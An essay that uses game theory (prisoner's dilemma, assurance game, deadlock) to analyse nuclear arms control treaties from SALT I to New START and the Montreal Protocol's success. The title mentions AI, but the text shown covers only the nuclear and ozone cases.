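# Nuclear, ozone and climate cooperation as games, and what carries over to AI

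## Three games and three regimes

Governments have negotiated limits on nuclear weapons, ozone-destroying chemicals and greenhouse gases. In each case they might all gain if they all held back, but each had to consider what would happen if it held back and the others did not, and no world authority could punish a broken promise. Political scientists and economists study such situations with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. They have described nuclear arms racing, ozone depletion and climate change using a few simple games, and some writers on AI policy now apply the same games to the competition to build advanced AI. The choice of game matters because a treaty that would succeed in one may be useless in another.

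Scholars of international relations use the word "regime" for the rules and institutions through which states manage an issue. The nuclear regime grew mainly out of the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union. Its landmarks include the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1972 SALT I agreements on strategic weapons, and the INF and START I treaties of 1987 and 1991.

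The ozone regime rests on the Vienna Convention of 1985 and the Montreal Protocol of 1987. The Protocol, which took effect in 1989, covers chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, and related chemicals.

Keohane and Victor (2016) put the 1992 United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change at the centre of climate diplomacy, along with two later accords under it, the 1997 Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement of December 2015.

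### Payoff rankings

Two players each choose whether to restrain themselves or defect. Restraint might mean not building a missile or not producing a chemical, and defection means going ahead. Each player has four possible payoffs, which game theorists label with letters. T ("temptation") is the payoff from defecting while the other side restrains itself, R ("reward") is the payoff when both restrain themselves, P ("punishment") is the payoff when both defect, and S ("sucker's payoff") is the payoff from restraint while the other side defects. The order in which a player prefers these outcomes, called its payoff ranking, determines which game the two are playing. The numbers below are arbitrary, with 4 for the best outcome and 1 for the worst.

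| Outcome for one player | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| T: defects alone | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| R: both restrain | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| P: both defect | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| S: restrains alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma the order is T > R > P > S. The name comes from a story about two suspects whom the police question separately, and Oye's *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985) gives the standard version. If both keep silent, both get a light sentence (3). If only one confesses, that one goes free (4) and the other gets a very heavy sentence (1). If both confess, both get a moderate sentence (2). Each suspect does better by confessing whatever the other does, getting 4 instead of 3 if the other keeps silent and 2 instead of 1 if the other confesses. So both confess and get 2, when they could have had 3.

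The assurance game, also called the stag hunt, swaps the top two payoffs, giving R > T > P > S. In Rousseau's story, a group of hunters can trap a stag if they all stay at their posts, but if any hunter leaves to chase a rabbit, the stag escapes. They all prefer stag to rabbit. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) translates the ranking into military terms. A state would most like general disarmament, then being armed while others are not, then an arms competition, and last of all being disarmed among armed neighbours. A player in this game defects only because it fears that the other side will.

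Deadlock is any game in which at least one side prefers joint defection to joint restraint (P > R). If both superpowers would rather race than sign, as in Oye's example, diplomats have no bargain to find. A fourth game, Chicken, has the order T > R > S > P. Joint defection is a head-on collision, so each driver would rather swerve than crash, but most wants the other to be the one who swerves.

### How much trust restraint requires

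The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game differ most clearly when a player is unsure what the other will do. Suppose a player believes the other side will show restraint with probability *p*. In the assurance game, restraint yields 4 with probability *p* and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 3*p*. Defection yields 3 with probability *p* and 2 otherwise, an average of 2 + *p*. Restraint is at least as good when 1 + 3*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, which means *p* is at least one half.

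In the prisoner's dilemma, the same calculation gives 1 + 2*p* for restraint and 2 + 2*p* for defection. In a single round, defection is therefore better by exactly 1 at every value of *p*, even when the player is certain that the other side will hold back.

The figure of one half depends on the payoffs chosen. For any assurance game the threshold is (P − S) / [(R − T) + (P − S)], so it rises as S gets worse. Jervis gives the example of a hunter who will starve if he does not eat that day, and who may well go after the rabbit even though he prefers stag and trusts his companions. If S drops from 1 to −7 and the other payoffs stay the same, the threshold rises from one half to nine tenths. The size of the payoffs therefore matters in an assurance game whose players doubt each other, even if they play only once, and two states with identical rankings may need very different amounts of reassurance.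 Oye writes that in games played only once the order of the payoffs matters and their size does not, which is right for the prisoner's dilemma, where one choice is always better, but not for this kind of assurance game.

### "Coordination" and its several meanings

A coordination game is any game with several stable outcomes in which the players gain by matching their choices. An outcome is stable, or a Nash equilibrium, if no player can do better by changing its own choice alone. The usual example is choosing a telecommunications standard, which Fearon mentions in *Bargaining, Enforcement and International Cooperation* (1998). It may matter little which standard the companies adopt, as long as they adopt the same one. On this broad definition, the assurance game is also a coordination game, because joint restraint and joint defection are both stable.

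Climate writers often mean only the assurance game when they write "coordination". The main example is the economist Scott Barrett, whose work on environmental treaties is used throughout the literature. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, Barrett (2013) applies the word to a game with two equilibria, one of which every country prefers. Barrett (2022) uses it the same way in slides on how to get countries to adopt a new technology, where a country that switches is better off if enough others switch and much worse off if few do. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* also follows this usage. Tavoni and Iris (2016) use the word more broadly, applying it to a game of Chicken. Readers should therefore check the payoffs before drawing any conclusion from the word "coordination" in a climate policy paper.

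Barrett (2013) reanalyses an experiment that illustrates an assurance game with more than two players. Milinski and colleagues put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. Over ten rounds, without talking, each student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common pot. If the pot reached €120, all six kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, each faced a 90 per cent chance of losing everything. If all six pay €2 a round, each keeps €20, and a player who paid less would make the group miss the target and could expect to end up with less. If nobody pays, each can expect €4 on average, and no player has enough money to reach the target alone. Five of the ten groups reached the target. Barrett argues that the others almost surely failed because the players could not talk, and that countries free to negotiate a treaty should succeed rather easily, as long as they know where the threshold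 is.

### What each label prescribes

The textbook remedy for a prisoner's dilemma is enforcement. W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory* uses the example of national defence, where everyone would like others to pay for the army, so nobody pays voluntarily and the government has to collect taxes. No higher authority can force states to contribute, so they must build penalties into the agreement or rely on retaliation. An analyst who believes the players face a prisoner's dilemma should therefore expect a treaty without penalties to change little.

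Players in an assurance game need reassurance, which may come from inspection, a visible first step, or anything else that raises *p* above the threshold. Making misplaced trust less disastrous may also help. Jervis notes that a state able to survive being cheated can wait to see what the other side does, while a more fragile state has to act on its first suspicion. Penalties matter less here because nobody wants to cheat a partner who is keeping the bargain.

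A pure coordination problem, such as choosing a telecommunications standard, calls for a focal rule, one that stands out enough that each player expects the others to follow it. Once the rule exists, nobody gains by breaking it, but players may quarrel hard over which rule to adopt if they prefer different ones.

Changing the payoffs can also change the game. In the prisoner's dilemma in the table, a penalty of 1.5 for defecting while the other side holds back lowers T from 4 to 2.5. T is then below R, which makes this an assurance game, and restraint is at least as good as defecting once *p* reaches two thirds. This kind of enforcement removes the temptation to defect but not the fear that the other side will, so even a treaty with good penalties may need some reassurance too.

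These differences explain why scholars argue over the labels. According to Fearon, much of the work of the 1980s held that cooperation is hardest in situations like the prisoner's dilemma, and implied that such situations are more common and fundamental in world politics than others. Snidal's *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma* (1985) argued that scholars were wrong to treat that game as the only problem of cooperation. Barrett (2016) makes the same complaint about climate diplomacy. In his view, negotiators have repeatedly treated climate as a prisoner's dilemma while relying on voluntary contributions, even though the international system is very bad at enforcement and very good at coordination.

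### Repetition and reciprocity

States rarely meet only once, and repetition can sustain restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma. The political scientist Robert Axelrod, whose argument Oye takes up, studied tit-for-tat, a strategy in which a player shows restraint in the first round and then copies the other side's last move. Let *w* be the weight a player gives to the next round relative to the present one. It is lower if the player is impatient or the game might end. Against tit-for-tat, a player who defects for good gets 4 once and 2 in every later round, while steady restraint brings 3 each round. Defection therefore gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later round, and those losses, weighted by *w*, add up to *w* / (1 − *w*). Restraint does at least as well as defection when *w* is at least one half.

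Repetition also affects which label fits a game, because it can give a prisoner's dilemma the payoff ranking of an assurance game. Suppose that *w* is 0.9 and that each player either reciprocates by playing tit-for-tat or always defects. Over the whole game, two reciprocators get 30 each, a defector who meets a reciprocator gets 22, two defectors get 20 each, and a reciprocator who meets a defector gets 19. Jervis had already argued that one can analyse an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma in much the same terms as the stag hunt.

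Oye lists several conditions for this result. The payoffs must stay roughly the same from round to round, which is plausible for yearly military budgets but false for a surprise attack that destroys the victim's ability to reply. Each side must be able to tell whether the other has defected. It must also be able to respond in kind, but a government's own arms suppliers and defence planners may resist cancelling a weapon even when the rival has cancelled one. A well-known objection is that players who know which round is the last will defect in it, and therefore in the round before, and so on back to the first. Oye answers that governments do not generally know when the last round will come.

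Barrett is less hopeful about treaties that supply a global public good, a benefit no country can be excluded from. He argues that their enforcement is generally weak, even when the game is repeated, if the agreement must be "renegotiation-proof", meaning that the injured parties must want to carry out the punishment when the time comes instead of forgiving the offender and starting afresh. When the punishment is to pollute more, the punishers also hurt themselves.

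### Why the label is hard to test

So far the payoffs have been given, but in historical cases nobody observes them. An analyst sees two states arming, infers that each prefers to arm whatever the other does, calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, and then uses the dilemma to explain why they armed. This reasoning is circular, and the evidence fits other games equally well. Two states in an assurance game will arm if neither trusts the other, and two states in deadlock will arm because at least one of them wants to.

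Oye repeats a warning from the political scientist Harrison Wagner that anyone who observes conflict should consider deadlock before asking why the parties missed a common interest. Anyone who observes cooperation should likewise first consider harmony, in which nobody stood to gain by defecting. Full compliance with a treaty is thus weak evidence that the treaty overcame a temptation to defect. Jervis complained in *Realism, Game Theory, and Cooperation* (1988) that the literature on cooperation under anarchy took preferences as given.

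A state's behaviour gives some evidence of which game it is playing. A state that turns down a verifiable offer of joint restraint looks like a player in deadlock. But a state that answers restraint with restraint might be playing either an assurance game or a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which it values future cooperation. To tell which, an analyst needs evidence of the state's preferences that is independent of the outcome, such as internal memoranda or cost estimates that officials drew up before they decided. Some scholars doubt that anyone can recover the real reasons behind a decision. O'Mahoney, who writes on method in international relations, considers this an overreaction to imperfect evidence, and adds that some of these scholars' own theories rely on claims about those reasons.

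Such documents exist, and Jervis (1978) quotes one. In 1903 a British army memorandum considered whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain built and Russia did not, Britain would gain a considerable defensive advantage. If both built, the advantages might cancel out, and Britain would only have spent a good deal of money. If only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off. The memorandum recommended building. Its ranking is T > P > S, which the prisoner's dilemma, the assurance game and the deadlock in the table all share. As Jervis points out, the memorandum never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build. That outcome is R, and its place in the ranking would have shown which of the three games Britain faced.

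## The Cold War arms race and what arms control achieved

Scholars who modelled the Soviet-American arms race mostly assumed the payoffs they didn't know. They usually treated it as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, according to *The Nuclear Arms Race* (Plous, 1993). Later writers proposed other games, which rest on different assumptions about what Washington and Moscow wanted and so lead to different conclusions about what a treaty could do.

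### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, traces this model through Glenn Snyder (1971) and Axelrod (1984). In this model, an arms control agreement is one of the stable outcomes that repetition makes possible, because each side threatens to build up its arms if the other violates the agreement.

That threat does not deter a side that expects to cheat unnoticed. In a 1979 model, Steven Brams, Morton Davis and Philip Straffin therefore gave each side a probability of detecting what the other had done. Suppose the payoffs are those used earlier for the prisoner's dilemma (4, 3, 2 and 1), and the rival copies whatever it believes it has seen, which is correct with probability *q*. Restraint earns 3 when the rival sees it and 1 when the rival wrongly suspects cheating, an average of 1 + 2*q*. Cheating earns 2 when the rival catches it and 4 when the rival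 misses it, an average of 4 − 2*q*. Restraint is better when *q* is above three quarters. If S, the payoff for restraint when the rival arms, falls from 1 to −7, the threshold rises to eleven twelfths because a false alarm does the restrained side more harm.

Governments that reason this way will limit only the weapons they can count from a distance. In the early 1970s, satellites could photograph missile silos but could not show how many warheads were inside a missile's nose cone.

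Fearon objects that the standard model of an arms race, a repeated prisoner's dilemma, starts afresh each round. Real weapons accumulate, so a missile built in 1965 still counted in 1975. The model also leaves out the possibility that a state will attack once it gets far enough ahead.

### Whether attack is easier than defence

Jervis argued that two states that want only safety can end up arming against each other, because many of the steps that make one state safer make others less safe. He called this the security dilemma. Britain needed a strong navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also raid any coast and cut off any country's trade. The British saw the German fleet as a threat and often overlooked how threatening their own fleet looked to Germany.

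The dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. It is then too dangerous for a state to wait to see whether its rival is peaceful, and the state cannot prove its own good intentions by what it buys. When defence has the advantage, a state can survive a rival's cheating, so S is less bad and restraint requires less trust. On this account, the game that describes nuclear arming can change with weapons technology, even if the two states' basic aims stay the same.

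For most of the Cold War, neither side could stop a nuclear missile attack, so each relied on its ability to retaliate. Jervis thought the best situation was one in which a state loses little if others cheat but suffers badly if cooperation collapses, and he wrote that mutual deterrence comes close to this because neither side can protect itself. A missile shield over cities could therefore weaken the incentive to cooperate, even though it looks peaceful, because a state with a good one would have less to fear from a breakdown and its rival would be less able to deter it.

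In Fearon's model, two states decide in each period whether to build one unit of arms and then whether to attack. The balance between attack and defence is a number, *m*, and an attack succeeds if the attacker has at least *m* times as many arms as the defender. If the states are patient and value conquest enough relative to the cost of building, both keep building until neither could win by adding one more unit while the other added none. When both have *a* units, adding one gives a ratio of (*a* + 1)/*a*, so they stop at the smallest whole number greater than 1/(*m* − 1). Each state builds one unit if *m* = 3, three if *m* = 1.5 and eleven if *m* = 1.1. If *m* = 1, they never stop building.

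In this model, better monitoring works like a larger advantage for the defence, because it shortens the head start that a cheat can get. The model is about conquest and fits tanks better than warheads. Still, its two states stop building without signing anything, so a levelling-off in weapons numbers in the historical record does not prove that a treaty worked.

### When one side did not want a deal

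All of this assumes that both sides preferred joint restraint to a race, but there is evidence that one of them did not in the mid-1950s. In *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, Evangelista studied talks that failed even though Washington and Moscow had come close to agreeing on the main terms of a treaty by May 1955. Declassified American documents indicate that the United States did not favour an agreement at the time, and Evangelista concludes that the game was not a prisoner's dilemma. This evidence comes from inside the government, but it covers only one government over a short period, so we can infer little from it about 1972 or 1987.

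The two sides in an arms race need not be playing the same game. Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985), in *Arms Races and Cooperation*, apply names such as "prisoner's dilemma" to each side's preferences separately and then combine the two sets of preferences. A state that would willingly disarm if its rival did may face one that prefers to race. They reject Chicken as a model of a long arms race because it is highly unstable. A state with Chicken preferences would rather back down than keep matching its rival year after year.

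*When Is an Arms Rivalry a Prisoner's Dilemma?* (Lichbach, 1990) builds on a pair of equations that Lewis Richardson used to describe arms races shortly after the First World War. In a common version, a state's arms grow at the rate *ky* − *ax* + *g*, where *y* is the rival's arsenal, *x* is its own, *k* measures how strongly it reacts, *a* measures the burden of paying for weapons and *g* represents standing grievances. States don't make choices in these equations. Lichbach took utility functions of the kind associated with them and worked out which two-player games they could produce. He tried two specific forms. Neither could produce the stag hunt's outcome, and one also ruled out the outcomes of Chicken but was compatible with those of a prisoner's dilemma or deadlock.

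A case much simpler than Lichbach's suggests why the stag hunt, or assurance game, is hard to get. Suppose a weapon is worth *b* to its owner, after its cost, and does harm *d* to the rival, whether or not the rival has one too. Then T is *b*, R is 0, P is *b* − *d* and S is −*d*. If *b* is positive, each side arms whatever the other does. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the harm exceeds the benefit and deadlock if the benefit exceeds the harm. To get an assurance game, the weapon has to be worth less than its cost when the rival has none and more than its cost when the rival has one.

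The choice of label therefore depends partly on why governments want missiles. Some want them for prestige, jobs or the power to threaten, and others want them only in response to another country's missiles. A government's motives may also differ from one weapon to another, in which case no single label fits the whole arms race.

### Plous's perceptual dilemma

*Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, by the psychologist Plous (1985), studied what the United States and the Soviet Union wanted, using survey data from the United States Senate and from a group that stood in for Soviet political elites, along with a review of both countries' public declarations. In a prisoner's dilemma, both players see the same payoffs. Plous concluded that the two sides saw different payoffs and that neither side saw the true ones.

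He called this a perceptual dilemma. Both sides most prefer joint reductions and least prefer disarming while the other arms, but each believes the other would most like to be the only one armed. For the 1993 article, he also surveyed members of the Australian Parliament and the Israeli Knesset, asking them to estimate what Soviet and American leaders preferred. He conceded in the article that the superpowers' preferences had resembled a prisoner's dilemma through much of the Cold War, so the new label was mainly a claim about its later years.

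Each side in this situation has the preferences of an assurance player but believes its opponent has those of a prisoner's dilemma player. Each therefore expects the other to arm regardless, and arms too. Watching the other side build does not reveal its motive, because frightened and predatory states both build. A cut is more informative, because a predatory state is less likely to make one. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its rival prefers joint restraint. It also thinks that such a rival would make a unilateral cut half the time, while a predatory one would do so 5 per cent of the time. If the government then sees a cut, its estimate should rise to about 71 per cent, above the threshold of one half in the earlier assurance game example. These numbers are invented, but they show why Plous recommended a clear, time-limited series of disarmament initiatives.

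The surveys are weaker than the theory. A senator gives up nothing by telling a researcher that mutual disarmament would be best, and would look bad saying anything else. People standing in for Soviet leaders may have guessed wrong. The Australian and Israeli legislators could describe how the superpowers looked from outside, which helps in studying misperception, but they had no special knowledge of either side's real preferences. Outsiders also disagreed with one another. In another Australian survey, of federal parliamentarians, a chamber of commerce, the army and peace groups, respondents saw a prisoner's dilemma more often than a perceptual dilemma.

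A stated wish for joint disarmament can also be a tactic. Perkovich writes in *No Losers* that hawkish American administrations have sometimes had to appear interested in arms control so that Congress would pay for new weapons. He says this is one reason Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, persuaded President Reagan in 1981 to propose abolishing a whole class of missiles. Reagan's public position that year would have suggested that he preferred joint disarmament to any other outcome.

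Mistaken beliefs about a rival have driven weapons programmes. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) published an argument that better intelligence about Nazi Germany in 1942 could have reduced the need for the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb, which cost 0.4 per cent of GDP in 1944. But the Allies' mistake was about how far Germany had got, and hardly anyone would say they had misjudged Hitler's preferences. Better intelligence can correct a mistake about a rival's capabilities more easily than one about its motives.

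### What the treaties limited

The labels imply different behavior toward treaties. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, governments should keep the limits they can monitor and exploit every gap in the text. In an assurance game, they should have little interest in exploiting gaps, and if one takes a convincing first step, the other should reciprocate. The same applies to a perceptual dilemma once the governments correct their beliefs about each other, which they could do without changing their weapons or budgets. In deadlock, governments should sign only limits that don't restrict anything they want to do.

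| Treaty | What it limited | What it left free | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | Launchers for long-range missiles | Warheads per missile, bombers | Its five-year term ran out in 1977 |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Defences against long-range missiles | Offensive missiles | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Missiles on ships and aircraft | The United States withdrew in 2019, after Russian violations |
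| START I, 1991 | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers for each side, by the treaty's counting rules | Stored warheads, short-range weapons | Expired in 2009 |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers for each side | Stored warheads, short-range weapons | Russia suspended participation in 2023; expired in February 2026 |

### SALT I, the ABM Treaty and multiple warheads

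The talks that led to the 1972 agreements began with a secret letter, quoted by Perkovich, that President Johnson sent to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in January 1967. Johnson wrote that Congress and the public were pressing him to build missile defences and more offensive missiles. He had no doubt that if he did, the Soviet Union would feel compelled to do the same, and both would bear "colossal costs without substantially enhancing the security of our own peoples". If he meant it, Johnson preferred joint restraint to joint arming, which rules out deadlock on the American side. He did not say how he would rank arming alone, an outcome he treated as out of reach because the Soviet Union would always respond.

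It is less clear than Johnson suggested that missile defence pushes a rival to build more missiles. Downs and colleagues consider a new defence that makes each of the rival's weapons 10 per cent less effective. The rival then needs about 10 per cent more weapons for the same effect, but that effect also costs about 10 per cent more, so it may decide to buy less of it. If its demand falls in exact proportion to the price increase, the two changes cancel out and the number of weapons stays the same. The rival builds more weapons if it is less sensitive to price than this, and fewer if it is more sensitive. Johnson's prediction fits a superpower that insists on being able to destroy a certain number of targets whatever the cost, which fairly describes how both governments planned for nuclear war.

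The ABM Treaty originally allowed each side two defended areas with 100 interceptors apiece. Both countries had missile defence programmes, so the treaty restricted something each had wanted. But they gave up little, because physics and economics favour the attacker, as Perkovich notes, and a rival could overwhelm a defence by adding warheads. Neither side would have gained much by deploying alone. The temptation payoff, T, was therefore low, and on this issue the superpowers were closer to an assurance game than the prisoner's dilemma model assumes.

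The two sides treated offensive missiles quite differently. The interim agreement froze the number of launchers, and the United States had already stopped adding land-based ones in 1967. But the agreement let both sides fit each missile with several warheads that could strike separate targets, known as multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs). The American Minuteman III carried three, so 550 launchers could hold 1,650 warheads. Over the 1970s, the number of American warheads on long-range missiles and bombers roughly doubled, and the Soviet number grew even faster.

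This growth was legal, but it made the balance more dangerous. In a simple example, each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker must aim two warheads at a silo to be confident of destroying it. With one warhead per missile, an attacker that fires everything can destroy only 500 silos. With three per missile, it can target all 1,000 using 667 missiles and keep 333 in reserve. Multiple warheads shifted the advantage towards whoever struck first, a change that Jervis and Fearon would both expect to make arming worse.

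The repeated prisoner's dilemma predicts this outcome well, since the parties kept the limits that satellites could check and competed where there were no limits. Deadlock would also explain a freeze on launcher numbers that neither side badly wanted to increase. Domestic politics contributed too. American presidents needed the support of military leaders to get a treaty through the Senate, and according to Perkovich they usually won it by funding other weapons. In early 1972 Senator Stuart Symington complained that the administration was using the talks "to sandbag the Congress into heavy additional arms expenditures". If getting a treaty on one weapon approved requires funding another, an analyst who looks only at the limited weapon will overrate what the treaty achieved.

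### Did restraint bring restraint?

Both the assurance game and tit-for-tat imply that when one side holds back, the other should too. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American think tank that doubts the value of arms control, found "virtually no empirical evidence" that American inaction had produced inaction elsewhere.

Wohlstetter (1974) had earlier attacked the related belief that American officials habitually exaggerated the Soviet threat and then overreacted to it. He examined 51 predictions about Soviet offensive forces from two defence secretaries' annual presentations to Congress. He found that after the brief "missile gap" scare, the forecasters had tended to underestimate how large those forces would become.

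These findings count against the view that exaggerated fear alone drove the race. They are weaker evidence against the perceptual dilemma, which concerns a rival's aims rather than the size of its forces. "Inaction" is also hard to define. The United States held its land-based launchers at 1,054 from 1967 but spent the following years putting more warheads on them. Soviet planners had little reason to see that as restraint, so the Soviet build-up of those years does not clearly show how Moscow would have responded to actual restraint.

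Compliance is just as hard to interpret. The Soviet Union built a radar at Krasnoyarsk that violated the ABM Treaty, then corrected the violation, much as the repeated game would predict for a cheat who gets caught. Russia later deployed a missile that the INF Treaty banned. Perkovich suggests that such cheating can mean the military balance has shifted against one party since it signed. The United States has tended to leave agreements openly instead. It withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002 while Russia was complying, mainly because officials wanted defences against states such as Iran and North Korea. Countries outside the two-player game had changed its payoffs, so the temptation to defect within that game does not explain the withdrawal. Jervis had warned in 1978 that leaders cannot bind their successors, however sincere they are.

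### Why Moscow said yes in 1987

The INF Treaty is the best case for distinguishing reassurance from a change in preferences, because the main US offer stayed the same while the Soviet answer changed. In November 1981, Reagan proposed that both sides give up all their intermediate-range missiles. Six years later, Mikhail Gorbachev's government accepted, to general surprise.

If reassurance explains the change, something must have raised Soviet trust in between. American policy is unlikely to have done so. In 1983 the United States began deploying its own intermediate-range missiles in Western Europe, and Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to build the kind of shield that Soviet leaders feared.

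A change in payoffs fits better, and it could have happened in two ways. In 1981 Moscow would have had to scrap missiles it already had in return for the United States not deploying missiles in Europe that public protest might have kept out anyway. By 1987 the American missiles were there, so Moscow stood to gain more from the same proposal. Alternatively, Soviet domestic needs may have changed the payoffs. Jervis had argued that urgent domestic needs weaken the security dilemma because they raise the cost of an arms race and reduce the net gain from exploiting the other side, so the state behaves as though it were less vulnerable. Gorbachev took over a stagnant economy in 1985 and planned to reform it, but military spending was an obstacle.

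Soviet reassurance of the United States also mattered. Under the treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States destroyed 846. The Soviet Union also accepted inspectors on its territory, which it had long resisted. A government hoping to exploit American trust would be unlikely to begin by giving up more than twice as many missiles. Most likely, Soviet preferences changed first, and the concessions then persuaded Washington of the change.

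The unilateral steps of these years are mixed evidence for Plous's remedy. In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped nuclear testing and invited the United States to join him. The United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in 1987. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that he would withdraw most short-range nuclear weapons from abroad and from ships, and Gorbachev replied with similar measures about a week later. No treaty required either step. The Soviet Union was breaking up by then, and neither leader wanted small, portable warheads scattered across it. Both governments would have acted anyway, so the exchange resembles an assurance game but shows harmony more than trust.

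### How much of the reduction came from treaties

The American stockpile peaked in the 1960s at about 31,000 warheads, and the Soviet stockpile peaked in the 1980s at about 40,000. Writing after Russia suspended New START, Perkovich put the American and Russian arsenals at roughly 4,000 strategic warheads each. Both had fallen by almost 90%, though this comparison is rough because the peak figures also include short-range weapons.

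Treaties do not account for all of the reduction in warheads. The American stockpile fell by about a quarter between 1967 and 1983, to some 23,000 warheads, before the INF Treaty or START I existed. Long-range missiles with multiple warheads spread rapidly in the same years, so the most threatening part of the arsenal grew while the total fell. New weapons can also reduce the danger. The Hudson Institute's *Twelve Nonissues and Twelve Almost Nonissues*, which argued against a freeze on nuclear weapons, gave the example of the 1960s move from bombers to missiles, which were harder to destroy and less prone to accidents. The treaties limited missiles, launchers and deployed warheads, but none required either country to dismantle the warheads it took out of service.

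Some of the limits clearly made governments give up weapons they valued. START I required the Soviet Union to halve its force of 308 heavy missiles, which American planners feared most and Moscow had spent heavily to build. The INF Treaty eliminated new missiles that worked. Neither treaty fits the view that governments give up only what they can spare, though the launcher freeze of 1972 fits it much better.

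The timing makes it harder to credit START I with the reductions, however. It took effect in December 1994, three years after the Soviet Union dissolved, and by then Russia could not have afforded the old arsenal. The treaty probably made the decline more orderly and let each side verify the other's cuts, but it is unlikely that Russia would have kept 40,000 warheads without it. START II, signed in 1993, would have closed the gap left by SALT I by banning multiple warheads on land-based missiles, but it never took effect. Attempts to limit weapons with ranges under 500 kilometres also failed, in part, Perkovich writes, because nobody could reliably tell whether an aircraft was carrying nuclear or conventional bombs.

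### After New START

Reductions in deployed weapons stopped in 2018, when the United States and Russia completed the cuts that New START required. Before the treaty expired, an opinion article in Common Dreams called it the last remaining missile treaty between them and warned that its end could bring larger deployments and possibly a new arms race. Kause (2026), reviewing psychological research on nuclear weapons in the month the treaty lapsed, noted that disarmament efforts begun in the Cold War had slowed. Of the nine countries with nuclear weapons, only the United States and Russia have ever negotiated limits on their arsenals.

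Observers use the same competing labels to explain why there is no successor. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) published an essay in August arguing that America's rivals arm because of hostile political goals and use arms control to gain advantages over the United States. If that is right, Washington faces states that most want to be the only side armed, or that would rather race than accept equal limits. Russia's violation of the INF Treaty supports this view, but its compliance with the ABM Treaty until the United States withdrew counts against the strongest version.

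Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, explains the impasse without assuming such hostility. He argues that both sides may gain from a deal and still put off talks, because each expects to have to concede more if it looks eager. Russian officials might want to keep arms control as a bargaining chip over Ukraine, and American officials would not want to secure a deal through concessions that helped Russia win there. Leaders also feel little urgency, because nothing since the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 has frightened them as much. In the terms used here, they still prefer joint restraint to a race but no longer think a race would be very bad.

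China makes the problem harder, whatever label we give it. It is expanding its nuclear forces rapidly after decades of restraint, partly, according to Perkovich, to make sure that enough would survive an American attack. American officials believe they must be able to deter Russia and China at the same time. Suppose this means that the American arsenal must be at least as large as the other two combined, while Russia insists on equality with the United States. Then both demands can be met only if China has no nuclear weapons. Deterrence does not strictly require matching numbers, and a government content with the ability to retaliate could drop its demand for a ratio. But three governments that insist on such ratios are deadlocked even if each would welcome a smaller total.

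The chain extends beyond three countries, because India arms in response to China and Pakistan in response to India. Perkovich therefore counts at least five parties to any settlement that also covered Asia. He suggests the United States could start by offering China talks on limiting missile interceptors in exchange for limits on missiles with ranges above 500 kilometres. Johnson's letter to Kosygin linked offence and defence in much the same way. The 1972 agreements came five years later, when the two governments each had only one serious nuclear rival.

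## Why the Montreal Protocol succeeded

The Montreal Protocol dates from the same year as the INF Treaty and has outlived it. It now has 198 parties, including every member of the United Nations, and they have almost stopped producing the chemicals it covers. The ozone layer protects every country, including those that don't pay to preserve it, so one might have expected many countries to free ride by leaving the expense to others.

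Scholars disagree about why countries didn't free-ride on each other's cuts. Some think the richest countries were never in a prisoner's dilemma because they were better off cutting ozone-depleting chemicals whatever other countries did. Others think the treaty mostly recorded cuts that governments would have made anyway. Barrett thinks the temptation to free-ride was real and that the treaty removed it by banning trade with countries that stayed out. If there was no such temptation, the treaty offers little guidance on how to overcome free-riding elsewhere.

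### What the treaty required and what happened

The 1987 text required industrialised countries to halve their production and use of the main CFCs by 1998, and to freeze three halons, chemicals used in fire extinguishers, from 1992. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) describes the 50 per cent cut as a compromise between the 95 per cent cut the United States proposed and the freeze the European Community wanted. Governments review the limits at least every four years, after expert panels report on the science and technology, and have tightened them repeatedly. In London in 1990 they agreed to phase out several CFCs. According to *Trade, Emissions and Environmental Spillovers* (Abman, Lundberg and Szmurlo, 2022), developed countries had to phase out CFCs and halons by 1996 and developing countries by 2010.

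Countries have phased out more than 99 per cent of the controlled substances, according to a World Meteorological Organization bulletin described in Down To Earth's *World Ozone Day* (2025). The ozone layer is recovering much more slowly because some CFCs stay in the atmosphere for a century or more. The 2022 scientific assessment panel expected ozone to return to 1980 levels by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to *Ozone layer recovers, limiting global warming by 0.5 Celsius* (Braun, 2023). The next assessment was due in 2026.

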